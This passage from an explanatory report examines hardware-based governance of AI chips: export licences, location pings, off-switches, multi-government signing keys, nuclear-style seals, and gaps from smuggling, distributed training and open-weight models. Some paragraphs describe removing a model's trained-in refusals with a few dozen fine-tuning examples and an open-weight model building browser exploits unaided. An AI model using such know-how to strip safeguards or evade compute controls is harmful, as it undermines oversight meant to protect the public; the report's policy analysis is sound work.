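| Nvidia | Identity and location reports from its Fleet Intelligence tool | Its contracts and the law where the customers are |
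| Malaysian authorities | A permit and 30 days' notice before American AI chips leave the country | Their powers end at the border |
| The German insurer and its data-protection authority | Evidence that customers' data is secure, and audits | They have no claim to the other tenant's data |
| Chinese authorities | Data held by the parent in Shenzhen | They can reach records in Malaysia only through the parent |

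The Malaysian company's first problem is the licence. It can apply for one by February 17, limit the Singapore firm to 333 chips, end the contract or show that the firm is training a recommender system. An application requires details about the firm's parent and the purpose of the work. The Singapore firm can usually give the Malaysian company business information that it holds in Singapore. If the information is in Shenzhen and US authorities request it for an investigation, the parent needs Chinese approval before handing it over.

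A landlord that cuts the tenant off could instead be sued in China. China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law of 2021 forbids organisations from helping to carry out foreign measures that discriminate against Chinese companies, and lets those companies sue. In May 2025, after BIS warned companies against using Huawei's AI chips, China's commerce ministry said that anyone who helped enforce the American measures might be breaking this law. A landlord with customers or property in China could therefore lose a lawsuit for obeying BIS, but ignoring BIS could end its supply of chips. A landlord with no business in China faces little risk from a Chinese court.

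The German insurer's data is easier to protect. The EU has not recognised Malaysia's data protection as equivalent to its own, so the insurer will normally need a contract with EU-approved clauses before it sends personal data there. Those clauses restrict what the data centre can pass to anyone else. BIS can locate a chip without claimants' names, but a monitoring tool that also uploaded administrators' logins or customers' internet addresses could breach the contract and the GDPR. The data centre should therefore report only chip identities, locations and total computing for each tenant.

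An inspection could undo that separation. An American official checking the Singapore firm's 400 chips would be in the same building as the insurer's servers, and might ask for access logs that cover both. Putting the tenants in separate halls with separate logs would help. Confidential computing would protect the insurer's data from careless staff, but it would also hide what the Singapore firm was training.

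An American cloud company running the same site could import more chips without the new licence for Malaysia, provided the exporter reported them, but it would still need a licence to serve the Singapore firm above the threshold. The German insurer might like this arrangement less, because the US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities with a valid warrant demand data that an American provider controls, even if the server is in Malaysia. The GDPR allows a provider to hand over personal data on a foreign court's order only if an international agreement supports the order or another of the GDPR's transfer rules applies. The provider could therefore be unable to comply with both the warrant and the GDPR.

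## Why countries distrust one another's security hardware

The owner of a data centre in Malaysia can read the American, European and Chinese laws that apply to it, but cannot fully inspect the firmware that Nvidia writes and signs for its chips. An American regulator sees a feature that locates or disables a chip as a safeguard, but to a foreign buyer it looks like a back door, a way into a machine that bypasses its owner.

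That suspicion is reasonable even if the maker is honest. A company could use an ordinary signed update to install Petrie's operating licence on chips it has already sold. Owners can refuse the update, but then they go without its security fixes. Even if a company truthfully says that its chips have no off-switch today, a buyer can't know what the company's government will order it to sign next year.

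The United States and China both have grounds to distrust each other's hardware. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden and published in 2014 described American intelligence staff intercepting network equipment on its way to foreign customers and adding surveillance implants. The United States keeps new Huawei telecoms equipment off its market because it fears Chinese spying.

### Nvidia's H20 in China

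Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker version of the H100, to comply with American export limits. In July 2025 the Trump administration reversed an effective ban on selling it to China. On July 31, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia to explain the chip's security risks and submit proof (Xinhua, 2025).

The regulator cited American evidence. According to TRT World (2025), its statement pointed to US lawmakers' calls for tracking and to American AI experts who had said that Nvidia's tracking and remote-shutdown technologies were mature. Supporters of location checks had been telling Congress that the technology was ready, and Beijing accepted their claim. The claim that both technologies were mature was about half right, because researchers had demonstrated location checks on the H100 but remote shutdown existed only as proposals.

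Nvidia denied the allegation the same week in a statement to the Associated Press that Fortune (2025) published. Its blog post *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware* also argued that its chips should never have such features.

Despite the denial, Chinese authorities had sent notices to a range of firms by August 12 discouraging them from using the H20, according to Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025). The guidance was strongest for government and national-security work.

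The pattern continued with the H200, a better chip. In January 2026 the United States began to consider H200 exports case by case, and it approved sales to 10 Chinese companies. Beijing then restricted the imports. About 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong in November, according to Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), while several large internet companies had received about 10,000 each. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter ending October 25, then stopped shipping them without saying why.

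Nvidia had about 95% of China's AI chip market before the export controls, according to Jensen Huang, its chief executive at the time, in ABC News' *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026). In the first half of 2026 its share was 34%, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in TechNode's *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%* (2026). The same figures show that Nvidia shipped 678,000 chips, 44% fewer than a year earlier, while Huawei's shipments rose from just over 300,000 to 572,000.

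Most of that fall had causes other than the back-door allegation. TechNode attributes it to American limits on supply and to growing Chinese output, and Beijing would want to help Huawei even if it trusted every Nvidia chip. The allegation doesn't seem to have frightened off Chinese customers, since some were paying smugglers for Nvidia's products. But the extra caution about government work is consistent with officials taking the risk seriously, and the allegation gave them a respectable reason for a policy they already favoured.

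### Whether outsiders could capture the access

Nvidia objects to built-in controls no matter who holds them. Its GPUs run in medical scanners, air-traffic radar systems and self-driving cars, and hackers could target the same switch that a regulator would use against a smuggler. The company calls this a single point of failure. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy, an American group that opposes the Chip Security Act, adds that American and allied governments use the same chips. A flaw in a location feature could therefore reveal where a military's computers are, and old chips might keep that flaw for years after the manufacturer had fixed it in new ones.

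Supporters of the Act reply that locating a chip requires very little power over it. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, argues in *The Chip Security Act* that a ping reads no customer data and can't slow or stop anything, so a chip in the wrong country would keep working as before. The ping would use the channels that already carry attestation reports.

The two sides are partly talking about different features. It helps to ask what an attacker would gain from each one:

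| Power over the chip | What someone who captured it could do |
|---|---|
| Asking it to sign a random number | Estimate where it is |
| Reading its attestation report | Learn which firmware it runs, and so which known flaws it may have |
| Controlling its operating licences | Stop it by blocking renewals, or unlock smuggled chips |
| Signing its firmware | Replace its software, and so perhaps read data or stop it |
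| Keeping a copy of its encryption key | Read whatever it encrypts with that key |

Nvidia's objection is convincing against operating licences and off-switches, which create a new way to disable many chips at once, but weak against pings. Nvidia already holds the most dangerous power in the table, the power to sign firmware, which exists on every modern AI chip.

Pings still carry some risk because the program that answers them over the network could have a bug, and it would run close to the chip's secrets. But the program would be short enough to test thoroughly or even to verify with a mathematical proof.

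The harder problem is whether users can refuse a location check. A check that a law or a supplier requires isn't really optional, and Nvidia plans to require one from some cloud companies abroad. The Action Fund quotes Nvidia's remark that optional software under the user's control is not a back door, but that remark doesn't cover required checks. The Action Fund also says that the Act forbids kill switches, when the text only declines to require them. That difference would matter to a Chinese regulator, even if an American lawyer might find it minor.

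### The Clipper chip

Both sides also argue about Clipper, an encryption chip for telephones that the US National Security Agency developed and the White House announced in 1993. It was meant to give the public strong encryption while preserving police access. Each chip had its own secret key, and two government agencies each held half of a copy. During a call, the chip also transmitted a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. Police with a warrant could use that block and the two halves of the key to decrypt the call.

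In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, found that the receiving chip checked this block with only a 16-bit checksum, which has 65,536 possible values. He showed that a user could get a meaningless block accepted in about 42 minutes, on average. The call would still be encrypted, but the police could no longer decrypt it.

Blaze showed that people could use Clipper's encryption while escaping its surveillance. He did not read anyone's calls, and no theft of the government's stored keys ever came to light, so the Center for Cybersecurity Policy's description of the flaw as one that allowed unauthorised access through the back door is misleading. Clipper is better evidence that users will evade a check they dislike than that hackers will take it over. Pings face the same risk of evasion, since smugglers have strong reasons to avoid them.

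Clipper failed politically because its intended buyers had no reason to trust it. The NSA kept the encryption method secret, so outside experts couldn't review it properly. Splitting the key between two agencies reassured few people because both belonged to the same government, and foreign companies gained nothing from the split. Private buyers were free to use other encryption, and only one commercial phone ever included the chip.

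The Action Fund lists three differences between Clipper and ping-based checks: pings need no new hardware, they can't read content, and companies rather than a secret programme would run them. The first two are convincing, but the third is less reassuring abroad, where buyers may see little difference between an American company and the government that regulates it.

### Chips that a buyer can inspect

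Letting buyers check a design can help them trust it. Petrie and colleagues want the guarantee processor, the second chip that would sit between an AI chip and the outside world, to be fully open source. This could also reassure buyers about the closed AI chip, because a remote shutdown command would have to pass through the open processor first. It would help less against a back door triggered by a pattern hidden in ordinary data.

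Publishing a design does not prove that the factory followed it. Petrie and colleagues say that the supply chain would need monitoring "to the satisfaction of all relevant parties". An earlier memo, *Mechanisms for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees (flexHEG)* (2024), did not cover the security of the assembly chain, although a suspicious government would look there first. It also suggested destroying a chip with nanothermite, an incendiary powder, if someone tampered with it, and igniting the powder automatically if the protection circuits lost power. A foreign buyer might see this self-destruct mechanism as the danger it was trying to avoid.

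Buyers can check the factory's work by taking chips apart and photographing the circuits layer by layer. In 2023, Puschner and colleagues at Ruhr University Bochum compared four finished chips with plans that a second team had secretly altered. They found 37 of the 40 differences. The three they missed were on the chip with the smallest features, which were still several times larger than those of a modern AI chip.

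This kind of examination destroys the chip, so a buyer can examine only a sample. If 1% of a large order were altered, a random sample of 300 chips would have a 95% chance of including at least one altered chip. At an assumed $30,000 each, those 300 chips would cost $9 million, which a government could afford but most companies could not. If the maker had altered every chip, examining one would be enough, provided the examiners could recognise the alteration among 80 billion transistors. They would also need the chip's true plans for comparison, which Nvidia treats as trade secrets. Sampling is least effective when a spy agency alters only a few chips on their way to one customer.

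### Keys shared among governments

If several governments had to approve each firmware update, no single government could secretly add an off-switch. The 2024 memo and Petrie and colleagues both propose having several parties sign updates. Petrie and colleagues also suggest that very large training runs could need approval from several states.

The difficulty is choosing how many signatures to require. Suppose there are *n* governments and an update needs *k* of them. A bloc of *b* governments can be outvoted if the others can reach *k* without it, that is, if *n* − *b* ≥ *k*. To be safe from that, the bloc needs

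*b* > *n* − *k*.

But a group of governments that can stop its rivals from imposing a rule through a chip update can also block every other update. Suppose updates must be signed by some number of nine governments, of which three side with Washington, three side with Beijing and three are neutral. If six signatures are enough, either side can impose a rule on the other with the neutrals' help. If the chips require seven, neither side can, but any three governments can block the fix for a security flaw, even a flaw that their own spies are using.

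The effect of a veto then depends on what chips do when governments don't agree. If the chips keep running under the old rules, a veto only keeps those rules in place. If they stop without regular updates, as in one version of the design, three governments could shut down everybody's chips by refusing to sign. A basic fallback version would make such a shutdown less severe, and Petrie and colleagues also list "irrevocably allowed workloads" among the possible rules.

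No group of governments has tried any of this with AI chips. Ansari rates cryptographic control by several parties as speculative, the lowest of four grades. Petrie and colleagues concede that their original vision of chips that check compliance fully automatically is unlikely to be feasible, partly because states would see it as violating their sovereignty.

### Seals and information barriers

Nuclear inspectors have decades of practice checking countries that don't trust them. In much of their work, they try to detect cheating rather than prevent it. An inspector from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) may close a container of nuclear material with a wire and a small metal seal. The agency first photographs random marks on the inside of the seal, then checks the marks against the photographs after inspectors remove it. A country can cut the wire, but it can't easily replace the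 seal with an identical one.

Tamper-evident seals could similarly protect an AI server. The memory attacks of 2025 required fitting a small circuit board inside the machine, and a good seal on the case would show that someone had opened it. Each side could add its own seal, so neither would have to trust the other's.

Inspectors need a different tool when the object itself is secret. For example, one country may want to confirm that a container holds a real warhead before another country dismantles it. Measuring the warhead's radiation would confirm this, but it would also reveal details of the design. An information barrier is a closed box that holds the detector and a simple computer. The computer compares the reading with an agreed threshold, and the box shows only a green or a red light. A test that runs a secret AI model on secret questions and releases only the score follows the same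 principle.

Both countries then have to trust the box. The owner of the warhead worries that it secretly records the measurements, and the inspector worries that it will show green whatever it measures. Britain and Norway began developing such a device jointly in 2007, so that both knew what was in it. The two sides can also build several identical boxes and choose at random which to use and which to take apart. Researchers at Princeton University used the 6502, a processor from the 1970s, reasoning that nobody could have planted a back door in it for a purpose that did not yet exist. The 6502 has a few thousand transistors, while an H100 AI chip has millions of times as many.

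AI inspections can't use such simple hardware, because nobody can run a large model on a 1970s processor. Inspectors would have to trust a modern chip that one side's companies designed. In most AI proposals, the chip under inspection also produces the evidence, whereas a nuclear inspection uses an instrument separate from the thing it measures.

Seals also work less well for AI hardware than for nuclear material. A container of spent fuel can stand untouched for years, but technicians regularly open servers to replace failed parts, and someone would have to witness each repair. Accounting can reveal missing plutonium but not a copied model, because copying leaves the original in place. Even for nuclear weapons, no disarmament treaty has yet put information barriers for warheads into routine use.

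The largest difference between IAEA inspections and off-switches built into chips is political. Ansari points out that the IAEA works with the consent of the states it inspects and can't disable their facilities from a distance. A country can expel inspectors if it accepts the consequences, but removing an off-switch from chips that already run its hospitals and banks would be harder.

### Buyers with few alternatives

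Most countries are not targets of the export controls and cannot make advanced chips. Ansari cites Bernabei and colleagues on governments that see the proposals as AI protectionism and American dominance, and Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who describe a "Compute Desert" of countries with few prospects of influencing AI by controlling chips.

European governments learned in January 2025 that being a US ally did not guarantee a supply of advanced chips. That month the Biden administration published a worldwide licensing scheme that exempted only 10 of the EU's 27 members from its limits on those chips. Poland and Portugal were among the 17 that were not exempt. The European Commission objected, and the Trump administration withdrew the scheme in May. If the licence were built into the chip, such a decision would be far more serious, because it could affect computers that a country already owned.

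Europe's main answer is to build €30 billion worth of data centres called AI "gigafactories", most of which have no funding yet, according to Stan (2026), in *Nvidia ships first H200 chips to China, but expects no data-centre revenue*. The data centres would put more computing under European law but would probably still run mainly on American-designed chips.

For the Gulf states, depending on American chips has so far mostly meant waiting for American permission to buy them. Trump announced large AI deals with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates in May 2025, but the Saudi company Humain and the Emirati company G42 had to wait until November for approval to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's GB300 chips each. They also had to accept American security and reporting conditions. G42 had earlier agreed to remove Chinese equipment to work with American companies.

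The Center for Cybersecurity Policy predicts that tracking rules will push such customers towards Chinese suppliers. The Action Fund predicts the opposite, arguing that if the United States can verify where chips are, it can sell to countries it would otherwise have to restrict. Neither offers much evidence. The H20 affair shows that even a proposal can give a rival government grounds to reject a chip, but China was the target of the controls and could turn to Huawei. G42 accepted intrusive terms because it wanted chips that nobody else could supply in the same quantity and quality. Buyers' willingness to accept hardware they distrust seems to depend largely on their alternatives, which are improving. Some analysts consider Huawei's best commercial chips roughly comparable to the H200, though Nvidia still led in training the most advanced models in July, according to Li (2026), in *China's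 AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*.

### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

The United States and China, the two governments that would matter most to any shared system, discussed AI in 2026. In September, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed to a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). They also agreed to set up a channel for AI safety, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*.

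Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November. Afterwards Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026)). According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side has explained how this would work.

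None of these headline results is a means of verification, though a dialogue and a safety channel could eventually lead to one and would be useful in an accident. The military promise would be among the hardest to check with hardware, because a chip can't detect whether an officer considered the AI's recommendation or simply pressed a button. Petrie and colleagues suggest, more speculatively, that guarantee processors in drones could prove what limits their software contains, but they say it would be very difficult to stop anyone from swapping out the chip once a war began.

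## How long adoption would take and what it would miss

Even if the United States and China agreed now to check each other's AI chips, engineers would still have to develop much of the equipment. In the April 2026 survey, Ansari sorted twenty proposed mechanisms into four levels of readiness. Some appear at two levels because they have an easier and a harder version.

| Level | What it means | Mechanisms |
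|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Working systems or prototypes exist | Cloud billing records; workload classification for cooperative customers; rough power monitoring; analysis of trade data; physical inspection; cutting off cloud customers; export controls; compulsory reporting of large training runs |
| Near-term | Needs engineering but no basic research | Classification of disguised workloads; identity checks for cloud customers; location checks by software; a chip register; remote attestation with commercial TEEs; outside limits on cluster size; broad controls on chip production |
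| Requires R&D | Plausible, but no working prototype | Metering on the chip; attestation of what a chip computes; proof of training; flexHEG; attestation that withstands a state; off-switches; remote slowing or disabling; licences that the chip enforces |
| Speculative | An idea with no clear way to build it | Shared control by several governments' keys; network limits built into chips |

Ansari also judged how well each mechanism would suit domestic regulation, a deal between two countries, a treaty with international inspectors, and voluntary action by companies. A treaty would rely most on metering, proof of training, flexHEG, off-switches, physical inspection and supply-chain controls. Ansari concludes that these are the least mature mechanisms, which is true of the checks inside the chip. But a treaty could start with physical inspection and supply-chain controls, because inspectors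 can already visit data centres and governments already restrict sales of chipmaking machines.

The ratings are one author's reading of published work. Ansari did not survey engineers, chose the more cautious rating when sources disagreed, and notes that secret work at chipmakers or intelligence agencies may be further along. Some of the evidence has also changed. Ansari rated attestation of AI workloads as needing R&D partly because GPU TEEs could not yet protect jobs that ran across several chips, but by June Asad and Grunseid were running protected models on eight chips.

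### How fast new chips would replace old ones

CNAS's estimate of 18 months to four years covers only the development of the on-chip mechanisms. Ansari quotes a further four years before enough chips have them. If work began in January 2027, that point would come between mid-2032 and the start of 2035. Governments can demand these mechanisms mainly because so few companies make advanced chips. In Ansari's scenarios that leverage fades between about 2032 and 2036, so on the slower timetable governments might lose it before the work is done.

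Sales figures provide a way to test the four years for deployment. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has doubled about every nine months since 2024, according to *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months*, an October 2026 analysis by the research group Epoch AI. If that continues, the total computing power of all chips doubles every nine months too. After *t* months it is 2^(*t*/9) times as large, and the chips from before the start make up only 1 ÷ 2^(*t*/9) of it. If every chip sold since then has the new feature, the share of computing power with the feature is

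1 − 2^(−*t*/9).

That gives 50% after nine months and 75% after 18. The formula also predicts that chips less than a year old hold 60% of total computing power, and past data supports this. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips added that year held about 67% of it by year's end.

But growth may slow. With the nine-month doubling time, all the chips ever sold equal about 13 months of sales at the current pace. If sales stopped growing on the day the feature arrived, new chips would make up 18 ÷ (18 + 13), or 58%, of the total after 18 months.

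Some chipmakers may also choose not to adopt secure hardware. Nvidia's chips account for over 60% of all AI computing power, and Google's and Amazon's for much of the rest, according to Epoch AI. If only the makers of 60% of new capacity adopted secure hardware, the share of computing power that has it could never exceed 60%.

| Assumption | After 18 months | After 36 months | After 48 months |
|---|---|---|---|
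| Sales double every 9 months; all makers take part | 75% | 94% | 98% |
| Sales double every 18 months from the start | 67% | 86% | 91% |
| Sales stop growing | 58% | 73% | 79% |
| Sales double every 9 months; makers of 60% take part | 45% | 56% | 59% |

Four years therefore looks cautious if every maker takes part and growth continues. But the four years start only once every new chip has the feature, and chipmakers usually introduce features in one generation while still selling the previous one. Epoch AI found that an Nvidia chip generation typically fell below half of the company's total computing power about four years after its introduction, based on older data from a period of slightly slower growth.

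### Chips without the feature

A small share of the world's computing power can still include many chips. After four years of rapid growth, older chips would provide only 2% of the total, but those that still worked would be as powerful as before. Running at a practical speed of 4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second each, about 4,800 H100s can perform 10²⁵ operations in 60 days. Smugglers moved an estimated 450,000 or more AI chips into China in 2024 and 2025, and the smugglers would not install an update that added location checks.

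Chinese chipmakers are unlikely to add a feature that Washington controls. In the first half of 2026, Huawei supplied 28% of the AI accelerators shipped in China, Alibaba's T-Head 7%, Cambricon 5%, Kunlunxin 4% and Hygon 3%, according to TechNode. Nine of the eleven Chinese suppliers in the figures shipped more accelerators than they had a year earlier. Ansari also cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which overly strict export controls speed up chip development in the rival country.

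These chips make up a modest share of the world's computing power. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022 has ended up in China, counting Chinese-made chips, and 72% in the United States. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia has an estimated 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, the world's largest AI data centre. Epoch AI also doubts that smuggling supplies the millions of chips China would need to close much of the gap with the big American cloud companies.

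Missing 10% might be tolerable in a worldwide count of computing power, but under an agreement between the United States and China, the missing share would include many of the chips that American inspectors most wanted to check. Checking them would require a feature that China trusted or inspectors that it agreed to admit.

### Training over the internet

Some checks assume that a large training run happens in one building. Developers can make that assumption less reliable by having distant groups of chips work separately for longer before exchanging results. INTELLECT-1, one of the 10-billion-parameter models that start-ups have trained across continents, exchanged updates only once every 38 minutes. Ansari also cites research in which large-scale training needed about a hundredth of the usual bandwidth between chips.

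Models trained this way are still far smaller than the largest ones. The programmer Simon Willison writes on his blog that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters. That is 280 times as many as INTELLECT-1. Krys and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, say it is unclear whether training with little communication can keep up with the best models.

Spreading a training run across several sites mainly defeats checks that depend on where the chips are and how they are connected. No single site's power meter would show the whole run, and limits on fast links would matter less. A developer could also split the work among cloud companies. According to a RAND analysis, the training of BLOOM, an open model from 2022, could in theory have passed as 58 separate jobs of 10²² operations each. An operating licence in every chip would be harder to avoid, because each chip would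 need its licence wherever it was.

The internet-policy scholar Milton Mueller argues that AI computing is just distributed computing, so governing it would mean controlling distributed computing everywhere, which is unrealistic at best. Ansari considers this the strongest sceptical argument. The objection already holds for small models, but it goes too far for today's leading models, which still need thousands of scarce chips. Ansari warns that large training runs could also become hard to detect within a decade.

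### Algorithms that need less computing

Better algorithms also reduce the number of chips needed to train a model of a given ability. Suppose the computing required fell by two-thirds each year. A training run that now takes 4,800 H100s for 60 days would, after four years, take about 60 H100s for the same 60 days. By the time nearly every chip had the new feature, a criminal might need very few chips.

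Prices for using models show how fast such savings can come. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an Epoch AI analysis which found that the price of a given level of performance fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the task. Hardware costs fell by only about 30% a year, so most of the drop must have come from other sources, including better algorithms, smaller models and competition. The cost of training models may fall at a different rate.

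The largest training runs have been growing, so a limit set at a fixed number of operations catches more and more ordinary models. Erben and colleagues, whom Ansari cites, therefore recommend raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ operations. But as algorithms improve, dangerous models can fall below a fixed limit, which is a reason to lower it. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) suggests that experts revise the limit regularly, and also when a model matches an earlier one's performance with less computing.

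A developer can get around even a well-chosen limit by training a large "teacher" model, never releasing it, and distilling its abilities into a smaller model below the limit. Lowering the limit far enough to block every small dangerous model would disrupt much academic and business work, according to a study by Puri that Ansari cites.

### Open-weight models

Open-weight models are the largest gap, because a criminal can use one without training anything. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) reports that on December 3, 2026, the best of them, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind the best closed models. This lag is the time since the release of the first publicly available closed model that matched Kimi's score on a general index of AI ability. It was 64 days when Moonshot published the weights in November. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open-weight model,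 was 177 days behind.

Other measures give longer gaps. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the lag at about 4.4 months, judged by the length of the tasks models can complete. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the best open-weight model is six to seven months behind in hacking. An earlier comparison, *How far behind are open models?*, gives four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. Developers can't easily train on questions they have never seen, so the private tests may be the fairer measure. Developers of closed models may also have stronger models they haven't released.

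Even with a lag of several months, anyone can still get very capable open-weight models. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe an offline test in which the open-weight model GLM 5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser. The model studied security fixes that Mozilla had published but users had not yet received, and used them to build web pages that could read files on a visitor's computer. It needed no human help, and the attacks cost about $1,000 per version. The researchers couldn't repeat the result with Chrome. When Anthropic restricts a hacking model to give defenders a head start, that head start may last only until an open-weight model catches up.

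As with stolen weights, the provider's classifiers, logs and account bans don't apply to a downloaded copy of a model. The copy keeps only its trained-in refusals. Britain's AI Security Institute found that a few dozen training examples could remove such safeguards within minutes, as Gomes notes.

Gomes objects that closed models have a similar weakness. In 2024 Qi and colleagues weakened the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, using ten examples and spending less than $0.20. But a provider can screen the examples customers submit, test the altered model and withdraw it. The developer of an open-weight model can do none of this once someone has downloaded it.

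How much hardware controls could still help depends on the model's size. At one byte per parameter, Kimi K3 takes up 2.8 terabytes, so running it would take two servers with eight B200s each. Export controls, identity checks at cloud companies and operating licences could all make those 16 chips harder to get. But 16 is far below the American threshold for rented chips, and a smuggler could easily hide two servers. Hardware controls would work better against someone who wanted to run thousands of copies for a large fraud or hacking campaign.

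Smaller models can run on ordinary computers. Free programs such as Ollama and LM Studio make this easy, and by 2025 the website Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models. Licences and location checks for AI chips would not cover those computers.

A chip could also check the model itself. Gomes's list of measures includes a cap on the computing available to unattested workloads. A chip with a guarantee processor might run an approved model at full speed and an unknown one slowly. But a hospital that adapted a model to its own records would change the model's fingerprint and need a new approval. Al Ramiah and colleagues propose "model locking" as one control. If a developer encrypted the weights for flexHEG chips, people could download the model but not freely run or change it, which would remove much of what makes open-weight models useful.

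Gomes argues that restricting open-weight models without offering a supervised alternative would push people towards less visible models and hurt countries that can't train their own. A 2024 study that Gomes cites found that only 30 countries host public cloud regions with GPUs. These are good reasons to be careful with bans. But Gomes's alternative, which puts the safeguards in the hardware, would take years to deploy on AI chips and would still miss the small models on people's own computers.

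### Who pays and who benefits

Chipmakers have already built the security features their customers want. Confidential computing protects a customer's data and model weights, so the customer has a reason to accept a slightly slower chip. An operating licence mainly protects other people, but the buyer pays for it and risks an accidental shutdown.

The extra circuits would probably cost less than that risk. Suppose that a company buys 10,000 chips at $30,000 each, and that Petrie's security blocks raise the price by 0.5%, in line with their share of the transistors. The company pays an extra $1.5 million. If it rents the chips out at $3 an hour, a licence failure that stops them all for two days costs

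10,000 × 48 × $3 = $1.44 million.

One two-day failure would therefore cost almost as much as all the extra circuits. Engineering work, tamper-proof enclosures and inspections would add to the cost. Ansari did not estimate how much chip area or power the mechanisms would use, or how much they would cost to manufacture.

A chipmaker could lose customers if it added a lock and its competitors didn't. Google and Amazon design many chips for their own data centres, so they would be restricting themselves. Ansari therefore considers mechanisms that require new hardware or cooperation between companies effectively unavailable under voluntary self-regulation. Governments could require all chipmakers to adopt them at the same time, or pay to develop them and compensate early buyers. Ansari advises funding the research first, because a law can't be enforced if it requires equipment nobody has built.

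For now, the shortage of AI chips helps Nvidia impose its tracking tool on cloud companies abroad. Nvidia would have less power to do so if supply caught up with demand or Huawei began exporting competitive chips in large numbers.
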